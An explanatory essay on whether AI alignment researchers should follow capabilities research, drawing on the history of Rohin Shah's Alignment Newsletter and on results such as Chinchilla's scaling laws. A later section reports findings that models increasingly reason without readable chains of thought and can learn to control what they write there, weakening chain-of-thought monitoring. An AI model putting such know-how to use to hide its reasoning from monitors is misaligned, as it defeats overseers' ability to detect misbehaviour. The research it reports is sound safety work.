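# Whether alignment researchers should closely follow capabilities research

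## The Alignment Newsletter and what following capabilities research means

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend and not cause catastrophe. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. It is a much larger field than alignment and produces more papers than any one person can read. Alignment researchers disagree about how much of it they should try to follow.

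Part of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what alignment research should study. Prosaic alignment assumes that developers will build dangerous AI with methods like today's, so its researchers have an obvious reason to know those methods. Agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of goal-directed agents in general, makes no such assumption. The Alignment Newsletter, a research digest that Rohin Shah began in 2018 as a PhD student at Berkeley, includes both. *Alignment Newsletter #31* (Shah, 2018) covered a series by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant on "embedded agency", the problem of how an agent should reason when it is part of the world it reasons about. One of their puzzles, which training a bigger neural network would not change, involves an agent that must choose between $5 and $10. The agent can prove that if it took the $10 it would get nothing, so it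 takes the $5. The proof is valid because the agent never takes the $10, and a false premise implies anything.

The same issue has Richard Ngo's summary of a discussion by two safety researchers, Victoria Krakovna and Jan Leike, about whether safety work based on machine learning would stay relevant if its methods changed. They went through a list of the work's assumptions and rated how much they relied on each and how likely it was to last. Giving those ratings seems to require some idea of where the methods were heading.

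A researcher can accept all this and still object that reading capabilities papers takes time away from alignment work, and that writing about new capabilities may draw other people's attention to them. Shah's newsletter is the best-documented case for weighing these objections, because it had a regular section on capabilities research for four years and Shah wrote at some length about what he thought the newsletter was for.

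### What counts as capabilities research, and as following it

Both definitions depend on the aim of the work, and one piece of work can serve both aims. In *Alignment Newsletter #28*, Shah (2018) put several papers on imitation learning, in which a system learns a task from human demonstrations, under an alignment heading, "Learning human intent", but put a paper that taught a simulated robot acrobatics from YouTube videos under "Other progress in AI". Both kinds of paper are about copying people, but a reader interested in alignment wants to infer what the person was trying to do, while a reader interested in robotics wants the robot to reproduce the movement. These interests overlap. The main gain in one of the "human intent" papers, by Ahmed Qureshi and colleagues, was that the learned behaviour carried over much better to new environments, which is also useful in robotics. Someone who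 read only alignment papers would therefore still read a fair amount of capabilities research.

Following capabilities research means regularly learning what new systems can do and how developers build them. Some ways of doing this take much more effort than others.

The lightest way to follow capabilities research is to keep track of what the best systems can do. A highlight of issue 31 was that researchers at OpenAI had beaten average human performance at Montezuma's Revenge, a very hard Atari game. Learning how they did it takes longer than reading the result. Their method rewards the agent for curiosity: a network with fixed random weights computes an output for each state of the game, and a second network learns to predict that output. Where the prediction is bad, the agent is probably somewhere unfamiliar, so it gets extra reward. An earlier version rewarded the agent for failing to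 predict the next state of the game, which went wrong wherever the game was random, because a screen of noise never becomes predictable. An alignment researcher who studies how rewards go wrong could use that detail, which isn't in the score.

Reading each week's new papers is a third activity, and it takes the most work, because nobody can be sure in the week a paper comes out whether it will matter. Issue 28 lists BERT, a Google language model that soon became a standard starting point for language software, by title and link only, next to a variant of a reinforcement learning algorithm. Someone who followed only the frontier (the most capable systems at a given time and the methods behind them) could have ignored that week's list and caught up on BERT some months later without losing much. Alignment researchers could therefore need to understand the frontier without needing to read papers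 every week.

Doing capabilities research is different from following it, though a researcher who only follows it can get quite close. In a podcast interview that issue 31 also summarises, Catherine Olsson and Daniel Ziegler, who had both left PhDs to work on AI safety, advised newcomers to read important machine learning papers and reimplement them. Reimplementing a published system teaches a researcher how it works but does not advance capabilities.

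### The newsletter from 2018 to 2022

The newsletter began as private weekly emails to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), the Berkeley group where Shah was a student. The emails covered anything from the past week that was relevant to alignment, and CHAI found them useful enough that Shah made them public. In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019), he dated the first issue to 9 April 2018, when it went to himself and one test recipient. The public announcement brought the list to 141 subscribers by the second issue, and after a year it had 889.

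That was already far more people than worked in the field. Shah estimated that even if most technical safety researchers and most people in AI strategy and policy had signed up, they would account for only 100 to 200 of the subscribers, and he had trouble working out who the rest were. The list kept growing without any publicity from him. It reached 2,443 in April 2021, and the *Alignment Newsletter* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, puts it at over 2,600 in May 2022. Fewer people read it than subscribed. The share who opened a typical issue fell from just over half in 2019 to about 39% in 2021, but the number of opens roughly doubled, from around 450 to around 950.

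Shah had help for part of this time. Ngo and Dan Hendrycks wrote summaries in the first year, and CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) reported that by September the newsletter had eight active summarizers, who could all choose to be paid, and a formal application process for new ones. By 2021 more than half of the contributors had stopped writing summaries and the rest wrote only occasionally. Shah, who had since moved to DeepMind, was again writing most of the content, and thought this suited a newsletter that had become more about his own views.

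The newsletter ended without a formal closing. The Alignment Newsletter Podcast's *Alignment Newsletter #172* (2022), subtitled "Sorry for the long hiatus!", came out on 5 July. In it, Shah said he had grown a bit tired of writing the newsletter and meant to resume, but could not promise a weekly schedule. Issue 173 followed later that month and was still the last entry in Shah's index of issues, *Alignment Newsletter* (2018), in November 2025.

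### How the capabilities section changed

A typical issue opened with highlights and then sorted its items by subject. *The Alignment Newsletter #3* (Shah, 2018) lists ten items under "AI capabilities". Three have only a title and a link, a fourth refers the reader to Import AI, another newsletter, and most of the others get a few sentences. One of these is a collection of figures on what common models cost to train and run, which Shah thought worth skimming for the concrete numbers. Another is an essay by the machine learning researcher Michael Jordan, who argued that excitement about human-like AI was distracting people from more useful engineering.

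Shah's comments in that section are mostly about machine learning itself and only occasionally mention alignment. He was puzzled, for instance, that one team had improved an agent by having it learn an additional reward of its own, since the method seemed to use no information beyond what the original reward provided. He did bring up safety when discussing a Google software library for probabilistic programming, remarking that the approach is well suited to theoretical analysis, which might make it easier to reason about safety. None of the issue's three highlights was a capabilities paper.

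Issue 173, four years later, is titled "Recent language model results from DeepMind", and both of its highlights are capabilities papers. One describes Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which beat the previous best result on 100 of 124 tests. The other introduces Chinchilla, a smaller model trained on more text. It also revises the scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, training data and computing power.

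The section further down, by now called "Other progress in AI", has only two items, but Shah explains each at length. The first is about agents that learn to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which they aren't told, by following an expert. Shah reports that the researchers found the agents needed a memory, training episodes in which the expert disappears partway through, and an extra task of predicting where the other agents are. For the skill to work in unfamiliar surroundings, the training environments also had to keep changing. The second paper is about a language model that looks up related passages in a huge text database as it writes. It often matched or beat Gopher with a fortieth of the parameters. Apart from job advertisements, the rest of the issue consists of one paper on the risks of language models and one guide to alignment careers. Four of the issue's six summaries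 are of capabilities papers.

The early issues suggest that Shah's interest in capabilities did not grow over those four years. Two of the three highlights in *Alignment Newsletter #23* (Shah, 2018), dated 10 September 2018, were already capabilities papers, one about robots that practise reaching goals they have imagined and the other about agents that train inside their own learned model of a game. Looking back after three years, Shah distinguished summaries that work as advertisements, telling readers enough to decide whether to open the paper, from summaries that explain the central idea so that readers need not open it. He had moved towards explanations across the whole newsletter, not only for capabilities papers, and had become choosier about what to include.

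Issue 23 also uses the heading "Other progress in AI", so Shah must have dropped "AI capabilities" between late April and early September 2018. He did not explain the change in his two retrospectives or in his later account of his editorial policy. The new heading better fits miscellaneous items, such as Google's newly launched dataset search engine in issue 23, but we can only guess whether that was his reason.

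### Shah's reasons for covering it

The 2019 retrospective lists five benefits of the newsletter, and helping alignment researchers learn about capabilities is not among them. Shah's first benefit was that technical researchers would know more about parts of the field outside their own subfield. He thought most of the newsletter's value probably came from widening the set of fields each researcher followed, though he allowed that it might not be doing this at all. The field he had in mind was AI safety, so a specialist in reward learning could widen their reading by starting on agent foundations, without reading any capabilities papers. His point may still have been part of a defence of the capabilities section.

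Shah also believed the newsletter improved the reputation of AI safety among AI researchers generally, especially in combination with good writing about current AI, because it showed that he was not ["some random outsider critiquing AI researchers"]. That is a reason for someone who writes about alignment to know the capabilities literature, because AI researchers may be more willing to listen. That would be true even if the literature taught alignment researchers nothing.

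Reader feedback provides little evidence of the value of the newsletter's "Other progress in AI" section. The 66 respondents to Shah's 2021 survey rated the newsletter 4.47 out of 5, and the benefit they mentioned most was keeping up with the field. However, the survey asked about formats, such as highlights and opinions, not subjects. One reader commented on the 2019 retrospective that the section was very helpful.

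About a month after that survey, in issue 149, "The newsletter's editorial policy", Shah gave a direct reason for covering progress in machine learning. He wrote in a parenthesis that a good model of how machine learning and artificial general intelligence develop "should be very useful for alignment research", but did not elaborate on how it would be useful. Before summarising anything, he looked for some plausible way the knowledge could help an alignment researcher. He still tried to cover almost every good new paper directly about alignment, but selected from work that was merely relevant to it based on what interested him.

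Shah had a stricter test for highlights, which was whether most technical alignment researchers would find the item useful to read. An important paper could fail this test if, for example, it was full of practical tips for training systems on human feedback, because many alignment researchers don't work with such systems and would skip it. Shah presented these criteria as a description of his habits, which might change. If he was still applying the test in July 2022, he thought most technical alignment researchers, including those who never train a language model, would find it useful to read about Gopher and Chinchilla.

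## Whether alignment work goes out of date without it

Shah did not say how a good model of machine learning's development would help alignment researchers, but his later work contains most of an argument. The argument is that developers will build dangerous AI with methods continuous with today's, and that those methods determine which alignment problems matter. A researcher who does not follow the frontier will therefore learn too late that the methods have changed, and may spend years on a problem that has gone away or miss one that has just appeared. The argument depends on all of these claims, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

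### Whether today's methods will last

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They assume that frontier developers will stay within the "current paradigm" for the foreseeable future. They define this as scaling up computing power and data, using learning and search to turn these into abilities, and finding algorithms that do so more efficiently. The definition is broad enough to cover both language models and the systems that mastered Go.

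The assumption could fail if progress stalled or a new paradigm replaced this one. Shah and colleagues think a stall before 2030 is unlikely, because computing power, data and algorithmic efficiency have driven past progress and can plausibly keep growing at roughly their historical rates. They also doubt that a new paradigm will take over soon, because existing methods have a long lead in expertise and investment, and no mature alternative looks similarly promising. If progress did stall, much of the plan would no longer be relevant, but there would also be much less danger. If a new paradigm took over, they write, "we will need to fundamentally reconsider our approach".

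Some of their reasons are practical. They could not plan without some model of how developers will build AI, and they find it plausible that powerful systems will arrive by 2030, so they favour safety measures that fit into existing training pipelines. These are sensible reasons to act on the assumption, but they don't make it more likely to be true.

A paradigm this broad can also last while the methods inside it change. In 2022 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argued that safety researchers need to understand how machine learning makes progress, and described a field that regularly discards its techniques. They wrote that almost nothing language researchers used before BERT still matters, and that someone worried about AI safety in the late 2000s could hardly have invented an algorithm that would still be useful. That person could instead have built datasets or trained students, which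 tend to survive such upheavals. Hendrycks and Woodside thought reinforcement learning was due for an upheaval, since large models had not yet transformed it, and that safety methods designed for it might become obsolete.

This history only partly supports following capabilities research. Following it is most useful when each generation of systems builds on the last. A researcher would only need to learn the methods once if they never changed, and if they changed completely every few years, this month's papers would be a poor guide to the systems that will eventually be dangerous. Recent language models seem to have built on earlier ones. Gopher, for instance, used nearly the same architecture and training method as OpenAI's earlier GPT models.

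Shah's own style of research depends on that kind of continuity. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in December 2025, he described prosaic alignment as looking at what goes wrong with current models, forecasting what will go wrong with the next few, and fixing it with fairly normal machine learning research. He said this work looks "very, very, very similar to capabilities research". He was arguing that AI systems able to speed up one should be able to speed up the other, but the similarity is also relevant to whether alignment researchers should follow capabilities work closely. He suggested forecasting perhaps a year ahead, which requires knowing what current models are like.

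Even if today's methods stay in use, the problems may change. In the transcript that 80,000 Hours published, Shah said that success in aligning current systems is weak evidence about the problems that first worried him, because current models are not yet capable enough to raise them. One such problem is overseeing models whose arguments people struggle to follow. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, took a similar view in an interview recorded in June 2026. According to Tom Reed's summary, Irving thinks that AI companies' alignment plans might work, but that nobody has compelling evidence that they will keep working as systems go from human-level to superhuman.

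### Problems that do not depend on the method

Researchers in agent foundations have a more basic reply, that the most important alignment problems hold for any sufficiently capable agent. Demski and Garrabrant's series on embedded agency, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has several examples besides the puzzle about $5 and $10. One is robust delegation, the problem of how an agent can build a successor more capable than itself and have good reason to trust it with the original goals. The weaker agent can't check the successor by predicting each of its decisions, because an agent that could do that would be just as capable. This difficulty comes from the gap in ability, so it would be the same for a neural network or a hand-written program.

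If problems like this are the ones that matter, a researcher could ignore capabilities papers for years and still work on the right thing. Shah and colleagues partly accept this. They list agent foundations among the longer-term bets worth funding, and the difficulty of supervising a more capable system is central to their own plan. But their proposed solution relies on current methods. In one version, two copies of a model compete to point out flaws in each other's answers, and a human judges the result. Although the problem is general, whether this solution works depends on what the models can do and how developers train them.

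Shah and colleagues also doubt that approaches offering general theoretical guarantees will be ready in time. This gives researchers in agent foundations some reason to follow progress in outline, so they can judge how many years their work can take. The older disagreement between Shah and MIRI makes a larger difference to what each side should read. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah has less faith than MIRI in proofs that an AI system is safe and more faith in researchers fixing problems as they come up. Researchers who take Shah's approach need to be watching for those problems.

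### How alignment problems have changed with the methods

One of Shah's own early projects is a good test of whether new methods can make alignment work obsolete. In 2019 he and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov published a blog post about learning people's preferences from the state of the world. It began with a household robot trained by reinforcement learning to pursue whatever its reward function mentions. If the designers forget to mention a vase, the robot may knock it over while cleaning. Their idea was that the room already contains information about what people want, since a vase would probably not still be standing in a busy room unless people had taken care to avoid it. An algorithm can therefore look for the preferences that would have made people likely to leave the room as it is.

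A large language model can learn from text that people dislike broken vases. Matthew Barnett, who took part in alignment discussions in 2019, later argued that if someone built a robot that cleaned well, broke nothing and let its owner switch it off, much of what the post had called the problem would be solved. He expected many alignment researchers to resist that conclusion and say they had only ever worried about systems far beyond human intelligence. Shah cautioned against reading too much into posts and papers written for a machine learning audience, since reviewers at the time could reject work for being motivated by artificial general intelligence. Another participant in the discussion recalled people saying explicitly back then that a fix for housecleaning robots might not help with superintelligence.

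Language models seem to have removed most of the problem the post described, that designers forget to state obvious preferences. Their success does not show whether a system more capable than its supervisors will act on the preferences it can describe, and the post set aside the separate question of how systems behave in unfamiliar conditions. Still, anyone continuing the 2019 project today would need a new reason for it.

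Some people predicted this. Paul Christiano, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, expected AI systems to become good at predicting human approval long before they became dangerous. By 2017 he also expected training on human feedback to work fairly well with language models, and he chose his research accordingly.

Safety measurements have had a similar problem. TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models repeat common falsehoods, was designed so that larger models would do worse. When Shah summarised the Gopher paper, he noted with surprise that larger Gopher models did better. The paper also reported that larger models replied more toxically to toxic users, but that this trend reversed slightly when the models were instructed to be respectful, polite and inclusive. Both results bear directly on safety but appeared in a capabilities paper.

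In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Hendrycks and colleagues compared many models' scores on safety benchmarks with a measure of general capability derived from ordinary benchmarks. They found that several safety scores, including TruthfulQA, correlated strongly with capability. If a researcher improves such a score, the next, larger model might have improved it anyway. These correlations come from models available by 2024 and may no longer hold, so anyone using them now would have to check them against newer models.

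Practical advice can also go out of date quickly. In the December 2025 interview, Shah recalled that two or three years earlier people had liked the idea of adding alignment papers and blog posts to models' training data, so that the models would know more about alignment and could help with the research. He said opinion had since more or less reversed, and researchers would rather filter such text out. A model trained on it might learn the persona of a malicious AI and adopt that persona after some badly designed later training. It might also learn the details of the safeguards developers intend to use against it.

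Shah told this story to explain why companies should not make firm commitments, and did not say that any capabilities result caused the reversal. Someone could perhaps have thought of both objections at the start. But the advice and the objections make sense only for systems that learn from huge collections of human text, so they support the narrower claim that the method shapes the problem.

The clearest case, chain-of-thought monitoring, is more recent. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and people or other AI systems can read those steps for signs of misbehaviour. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this a fragile opportunity for safety and urged developers to consider how their design decisions might affect it. Such monitoring has since become a standard safeguard. *How AI systems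 are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes it as typical for one frontier AI agent to review another's actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them.

The safeguard weakens if a model can solve hard problems without writing anything down. In the institute's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without any written working. No earlier model the institute tested had solved problems this way that would take longer than about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the institute's full account, concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

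Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models reason better without writing out their steps when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. They also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling what they write in their chains of thought. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had reported that this control was low across frontier models and treated the weakness as reassuring. The two findings are compatible, but a researcher who designed a monitoring scheme around low control would want to know what can increase it.

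Wang and colleagues call their measures imperfect proxies, and monitoring may remain useful for some time. A year before these results, Shah's median estimate was that it would remain useful for another four or five years. Even so, developers are changing how well this important alignment method works through ordinary decisions about training and architecture, which they make mostly to improve performance.

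### How soon a researcher needs to know

Somebody who read only alignment research would have had both sets of findings on the day they came out, because Wang and colleagues published on OpenAI's alignment blog and the AI Security Institute is a safety organisation. The argument for following capabilities research directly therefore has to be that alignment publications arrive too late or leave too much out.

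Shah's summary of the Chinchilla paper gives some idea of what someone gains by reading the paper directly. Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of computing power, C, and must choose the number of parameters in a model, N, and the amount of text to train it on, D. The scaling law assumes that the best N grows in proportion to C^a and the best D to C^b. Because training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, a and b must add to 1.

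The Chinchilla researchers estimated the exponents by fixing a compute budget, training models of various sizes with it, and fitting a curve to the models' prediction errors. The lowest point of the curve marked the best size for that budget, and they repeated this with other budgets to find how the best size grows with compute. This method put a at 0.49, and two others put it at 0.5 and 0.46. If both exponents are 0.5, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 3.2 times as large on 3.2 times as much text. The earlier scaling law had put a at 0.74, which implied a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. Developers had been making their models too big and training them on too little text. Chinchilla used the same training compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data, and it did better on a wide range of tests.

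Shah was most interested in what this meant for timelines, the estimates of when AI of a given ability will arrive. The result shortens timelines for someone who extrapolates from past progress, because developers can now get more from the same computing power. It may lengthen them for someone who uses "biological anchors", a method that starts from an estimate of how large a model would have to be, based partly on comparisons with the human brain. Training a model ten times as large takes 100 times the compute under the new law, up from about 22 times under the old one. Shah noted that a forecaster might also decide that a smaller model would be enough, but he saw little in the result to justify that, so longer timelines might be right overall.

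This is a weaker argument for following capabilities research than it first looks. Chinchilla did not add or remove an alignment problem. It mattered for decisions that depend on timelines, such as whether to start a ten-year project, and even there a careful reader could not be sure which way to adjust.

It also wasn't urgent. The paper appeared at the end of March 2022 and Shah's summary in late July, though he worked at DeepMind, where the research was done. It is hard to think of an alignment project that a four-month delay would have spoiled. Shah took longer than that to change his mind about deep learning. In June 2018 OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, surprised him because its methods were so simple. He spent months trying to understand why it worked, was still sceptical of deep learning that December, and reached roughly his present views by the middle of 2019.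 He needed to know about OpenAI Five, but hearing about it a few weeks later would probably have made little difference.

Following capabilities research closely can even mislead alignment researchers. Christiano once expected reinforcement learning to use most of the computing power in advanced systems, and worried that this would make alignment harder. After it had played a much smaller part for several years, he wrote that he had been wrong. Reinforcement learning has since become central to frontier training again with the development of reasoning models, so his original worry now looks more accurate than his correction.

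Sometimes the capabilities literature does not have the answer either. Jeremy Kahn (2026), a journalist at *Fortune*, reported in September that safety experts were alarmed by part of Astra's architecture, a "looped Transformer". Such a model passes its internal state through the same layers more than once before producing the next piece of text, so it can do more computation that nobody can read. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, replied that ordinary layers also do computation that nobody can read, and that a larger model would have the same effect. How much the change mattered depended partly on how many loops Astra used and whether OpenAI could add more. The papers published by then did not give the number of loops, so *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, an assessment written for alignment researchers, guessed three or four.

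Shah and colleagues propose paying attention more selectively. They set aside risks that depend on abilities not yet foreseeable, because they think safeguards are much easier to design once researchers know how an ability will arise, and they name signs to watch for. One such risk is that a system's goals might drift as it learns new concepts while in use. They think current models are too weak at this kind of learning for the risk to be pressing, so they recommend monitoring that one ability. A researcher can do this by checking a few results regularly.

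The approach relies on abilities growing fairly smoothly as developers add computing power and research effort. Shah and colleagues expect that to continue, but they also think AI could automate much of the research and make progress far faster in calendar time. A four-month delay that was harmless in 2022 would then cover much more change, and the year-old models that some safety papers still treat as current would be a worse guide than they are now. Even someone who read capabilities papers promptly would miss some changes. Shah told Wiblin that a model's abilities are unlikely to jump unexpectedly between versions but that its tendency to misbehave could, because small changes late in training can have large effects. Developers have to test each new model to find out whether this has happened.

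## What following costs in time, and how researchers ration their reading

Reading capabilities research takes time away from alignment work. Few people work on alignment, and those who try to keep up with the much larger capabilities field may finish less of their own work or drift towards fashionable topics. How much this matters depends partly on how many hours the reading takes, and few researchers have published that figure. Shah has published his hours, but they cover the whole newsletter and don't separate capabilities papers from alignment papers.

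### The hours behind the newsletter

After a year, Shah estimated that each issue took 15 to 20 hours, of which Ngo and Hendrycks did 2 to 5. His own total for the year was 700 to 800 hours. He counted only 300 to 400 of those as extra, because he would have read and summarised many of the papers anyway. That is still about eight to ten weeks of full-time work. Shah compared it to the total time he had spent on two research projects, including the papers, blog posts and talks. One project was on learning preferences from the state of the world, and the other was on learning people's biases.

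The extra time grew during the year because Shah wanted to read less. At first he was keen to read and summarise a lot of papers for his own benefit, so the newsletter added only 4 or 5 hours to his week. A year later he still spent about 15 hours on each issue, but the newsletter added 8 to 10. The work he would have done anyway had fallen from about 10 hours a week to between 5 and 7. He had started the newsletter while new to the field, and he later wrote that his views on alignment settled shortly after that first year. Wide reading may be worth more to a newcomer, who doesn't yet know which papers matter, than to someone with a settled research programme.

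Shah's best guess was that the newsletter was worth the time it took, but he thought there was a real chance he would change his mind if he better understood what readers got from it. He was more certain that he shouldn't cover everything. When a reader proposed an exhaustive database of safety research, he agreed that it would be valuable but suspected that a full-time researcher like himself would do more good by doing research than by summarising all of it. The case against reading capabilities papers exhaustively must be stronger, since he was talking about the safety literature, which his readers needed most.

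Choosing papers took him much less time than reading them. He thought he could decide fairly accurately in about five minutes whether something belonged in the newsletter.

### Whether one person's reading saves time for others

A newsletter can save its readers more time in total than it takes to write. If an issue takes H hours to produce and N researchers read it, each of them has to save 60 × H / N minutes to make up for the time spent producing it. With 100 researchers, the low end of Shah's estimate of how many might subscribe, an issue that takes 15 to 20 hours has to save each of them 9 to 12 minutes, roughly the time it takes to skim one paper. If only half of them open the issue, each reader has to save 18 to 24 minutes.

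This leaves out the time that readers spend on the newsletter itself. Someone who takes 20 minutes to read an issue needs to save about half an hour elsewhere to come out ten minutes ahead. The estimate also assumes that readers would otherwise have read the papers, whereas Shah mainly hoped to widen the set of fields each researcher followed. Learning about a paper they would never have opened takes readers extra time, and any benefit comes later, in better research. Shah's hours also aren't quite equivalent to the hours his readers save, because he could have used his for a project, while ten minutes saved by each of a hundred people may not add up to any research.

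The newsletter could also do harm through what Shah called an information cascade. Nearly everyone in the field read it, so they might all come to believe something because it appeared there. Each of them would then see that everyone else believed it and become too confident, although the agreement came from a single source. Shah wasn't very worried, because he thought the newsletter contained too much for any one idea to spread widely unless he kept repeating it, and not everyone had accepted the idea he had repeated most, his opposition to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky's way of thinking about AI safety.

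Two things he reported make the risk look somewhat larger. Apart from one colleague he often talked to, he got a comment on the newsletter's content only once every three or four weeks, so mistakes could easily have gone uncorrected. By 2021 he was also choosing articles partly by how well they fitted his own understanding of alignment. He warned readers about this and said other researchers would pick quite a different set, especially of academic papers. A field that relies on one person to follow capabilities research saves a lot of time, but it also misses what that person overlooks. Having two or three people with different views do the reading would take more time but would probably be worth it.

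### How individual researchers limit their reading

In 2021 Shah advised busy subscribers to read only the highlights. The busiest could skip the weekly issue and instead search his spreadsheet of summaries whenever they came across a paper that looked interesting. Shah used the spreadsheet this way himself, a couple of times a week in 2019. With this method a researcher reads about a result when it bears on their work, and spends almost no time in weeks when nothing does. However, they can only look up what they have already heard of.

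One reader, who built infrastructure for technical researchers, wanted a quarterly or yearly summary of the papers and trends that had turned out to matter, since these are much easier to identify by then. Shah suggested that the reader take the most interesting papers from an annual review of the alignment literature and look up his summaries of them. The review would also give the reader a view of the field other than Shah's.

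Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, saved time by writing less. He started a weekly roundup of papers that safety researchers might not have seen, linking to each paper, copying its abstract and sometimes adding a few thoughts. He hoped that spending little effort on summaries would let him publish every week, but doubted that he could cover ten papers each time. This leaves more work for readers, who have to get through the abstracts themselves.

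Pope's first list also shows how a narrow interest can guide wide reading. Four of its ten papers, none of them on alignment, are about which patterns a neural network learns first and whether early learning crowds out later learning. Pope wanted to know whether values instilled early in training, while a model is still weak enough for developers to supervise, would survive later training. He was searching the machine learning literature for evidence on an alignment problem he already had, which is a much smaller task than keeping up with the field.

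A careers guide for empirical safety researchers recommends more regular reading, at least one new paper a day, but very little time on each. The reader goes through a paper in passes, deciding after each whether to continue: the title, the abstract, the first figure, all the figures, the introduction and conclusion, and finally selected sections. The guide's author usually stops within the first three or four passes and aims to get something useful out of a paper in 10 to 15 minutes. At one paper each working day, that comes to about an hour a week, which is far less than Shah spent and manageable for anyone who works full time.

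The guide also warns that more than 99% of papers will not matter in a few months. If so, someone who skimmed one randomly chosen paper every working day would find at most two or three a year that lasted. The author tells readers to filter hard by their own interests, and values daily practice mostly because it builds background knowledge that makes later papers quicker to understand. The guide also says that anyone researching what is popular now is too late, and suggests choosing topics 6 to 12 months ahead. That requires some knowledge of where the field is going, but it is also a warning against choosing topics based on the week's papers.

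Theorists may need to follow capabilities research less closely, because some of their problems do not depend on how developers build AI. One theorist, who had been a software engineer for ten years, argued that alignment theorists waste time on machine learning courses that have them build basic networks, and that they would learn more efficiently from other people's mistakes than from their own. He kept up with the field through a podcast, *Machine Learning Street Talk*. A critic replied that engineering lets people run experiments quickly, which makes it harder to stay wrong. Both could be right, since a podcast can help a theorist keep up with machine learning without spending much time, but it can't help him test an idea, which was the critic's concern.

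### Having an AI system do the reading

In 2026 a former quantitative trader who was new to AI safety had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, read much of the safety literature. Claude first found about 350 papers through searches and existing lists. The trader then collected about 8,000 papers that cited at least three of these. Claude read the roughly 3,000 it confidently classed as AI safety, summarised them and tagged them by subject. The finished database held nearly 4,000 papers published since 2020. An AI system working on a particular problem could scan the short entries and choose which papers to read in full.

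This is close to Shah's spreadsheet, but with almost no human reading. If a machine's summary were as useful as a researcher's, the break-even figure would be tiny. But Shah thought his opinions were probably the newsletter's most important feature. Authors tend to believe in their own ideas, and many papers are written to impress, so readers benefit from the judgement of a researcher who did not do the work. Claude also scored each paper for novelty and applicability, but the trader advised people not to rely much on the scores. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and newer ones may judge papers better. The selection method also follows citations between papers, so it under-represents blog posts, where alignment researchers publish a good deal of their work.

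Many of the safety papers, probably most, seemed to the trader to exist to advance academic careers. Some treated results from models more than a year old as if they described the current state of AI. The trader didn't object to experiments on small or old models, only to presenting them as current. This was an impression rather than a count, but it matters for anyone who plans to learn about the frontier from safety papers alone. They will sometimes read outdated results presented as current, and they need some direct knowledge of current systems to notice.

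### What people outside the laboratories can follow

None of these methods helps with unpublished work. The leading laboratories now withhold many of their techniques and keep some models for internal use, so outsiders often have to use a few numbers to infer what has changed.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published unusually informative data: the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, measured on text it had not seen, so a lower loss means better prediction. Pachocki wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the decision to publish took some thought, because the figures show competitors where OpenAI stands. Raschka, in *Pre-training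 is (still) not plateauing* (2026), welcomed the release as rare transparency from a closed laboratory. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing his own company's curve, and agreed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that laboratories rarely share such data.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an analysis two days after OpenAI's post. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) took OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models, all measured on the same set of the company's own code, and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

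gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, argued in *gw's Shortform* that public information already explained the numbers. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the research it had saved up and then used computing power that was already available. gw did not claim to know that this was true, but thought METR should have treated it as the default explanation. It would affect forecasts, because OpenAI would at some point finish catching up.

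Part of the pattern could also come from the measurement. OpenAI says its test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape was an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubted this but noted that OpenAI changed how it cuts text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the figures may not correct for the change. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so without a correction the progress before 2026 would look slower than it was.

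The loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz noted that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little on OpenAI's chart. An alignment researcher who had followed only the loss would have missed reasoning models and the chain-of-thought monitoring that came with them. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025), an overview on the Alignment Forum, had already explained that loss does not accurately measure how well models do useful tasks. Reading one such overview a year would have been enough to interpret the chart with some care.

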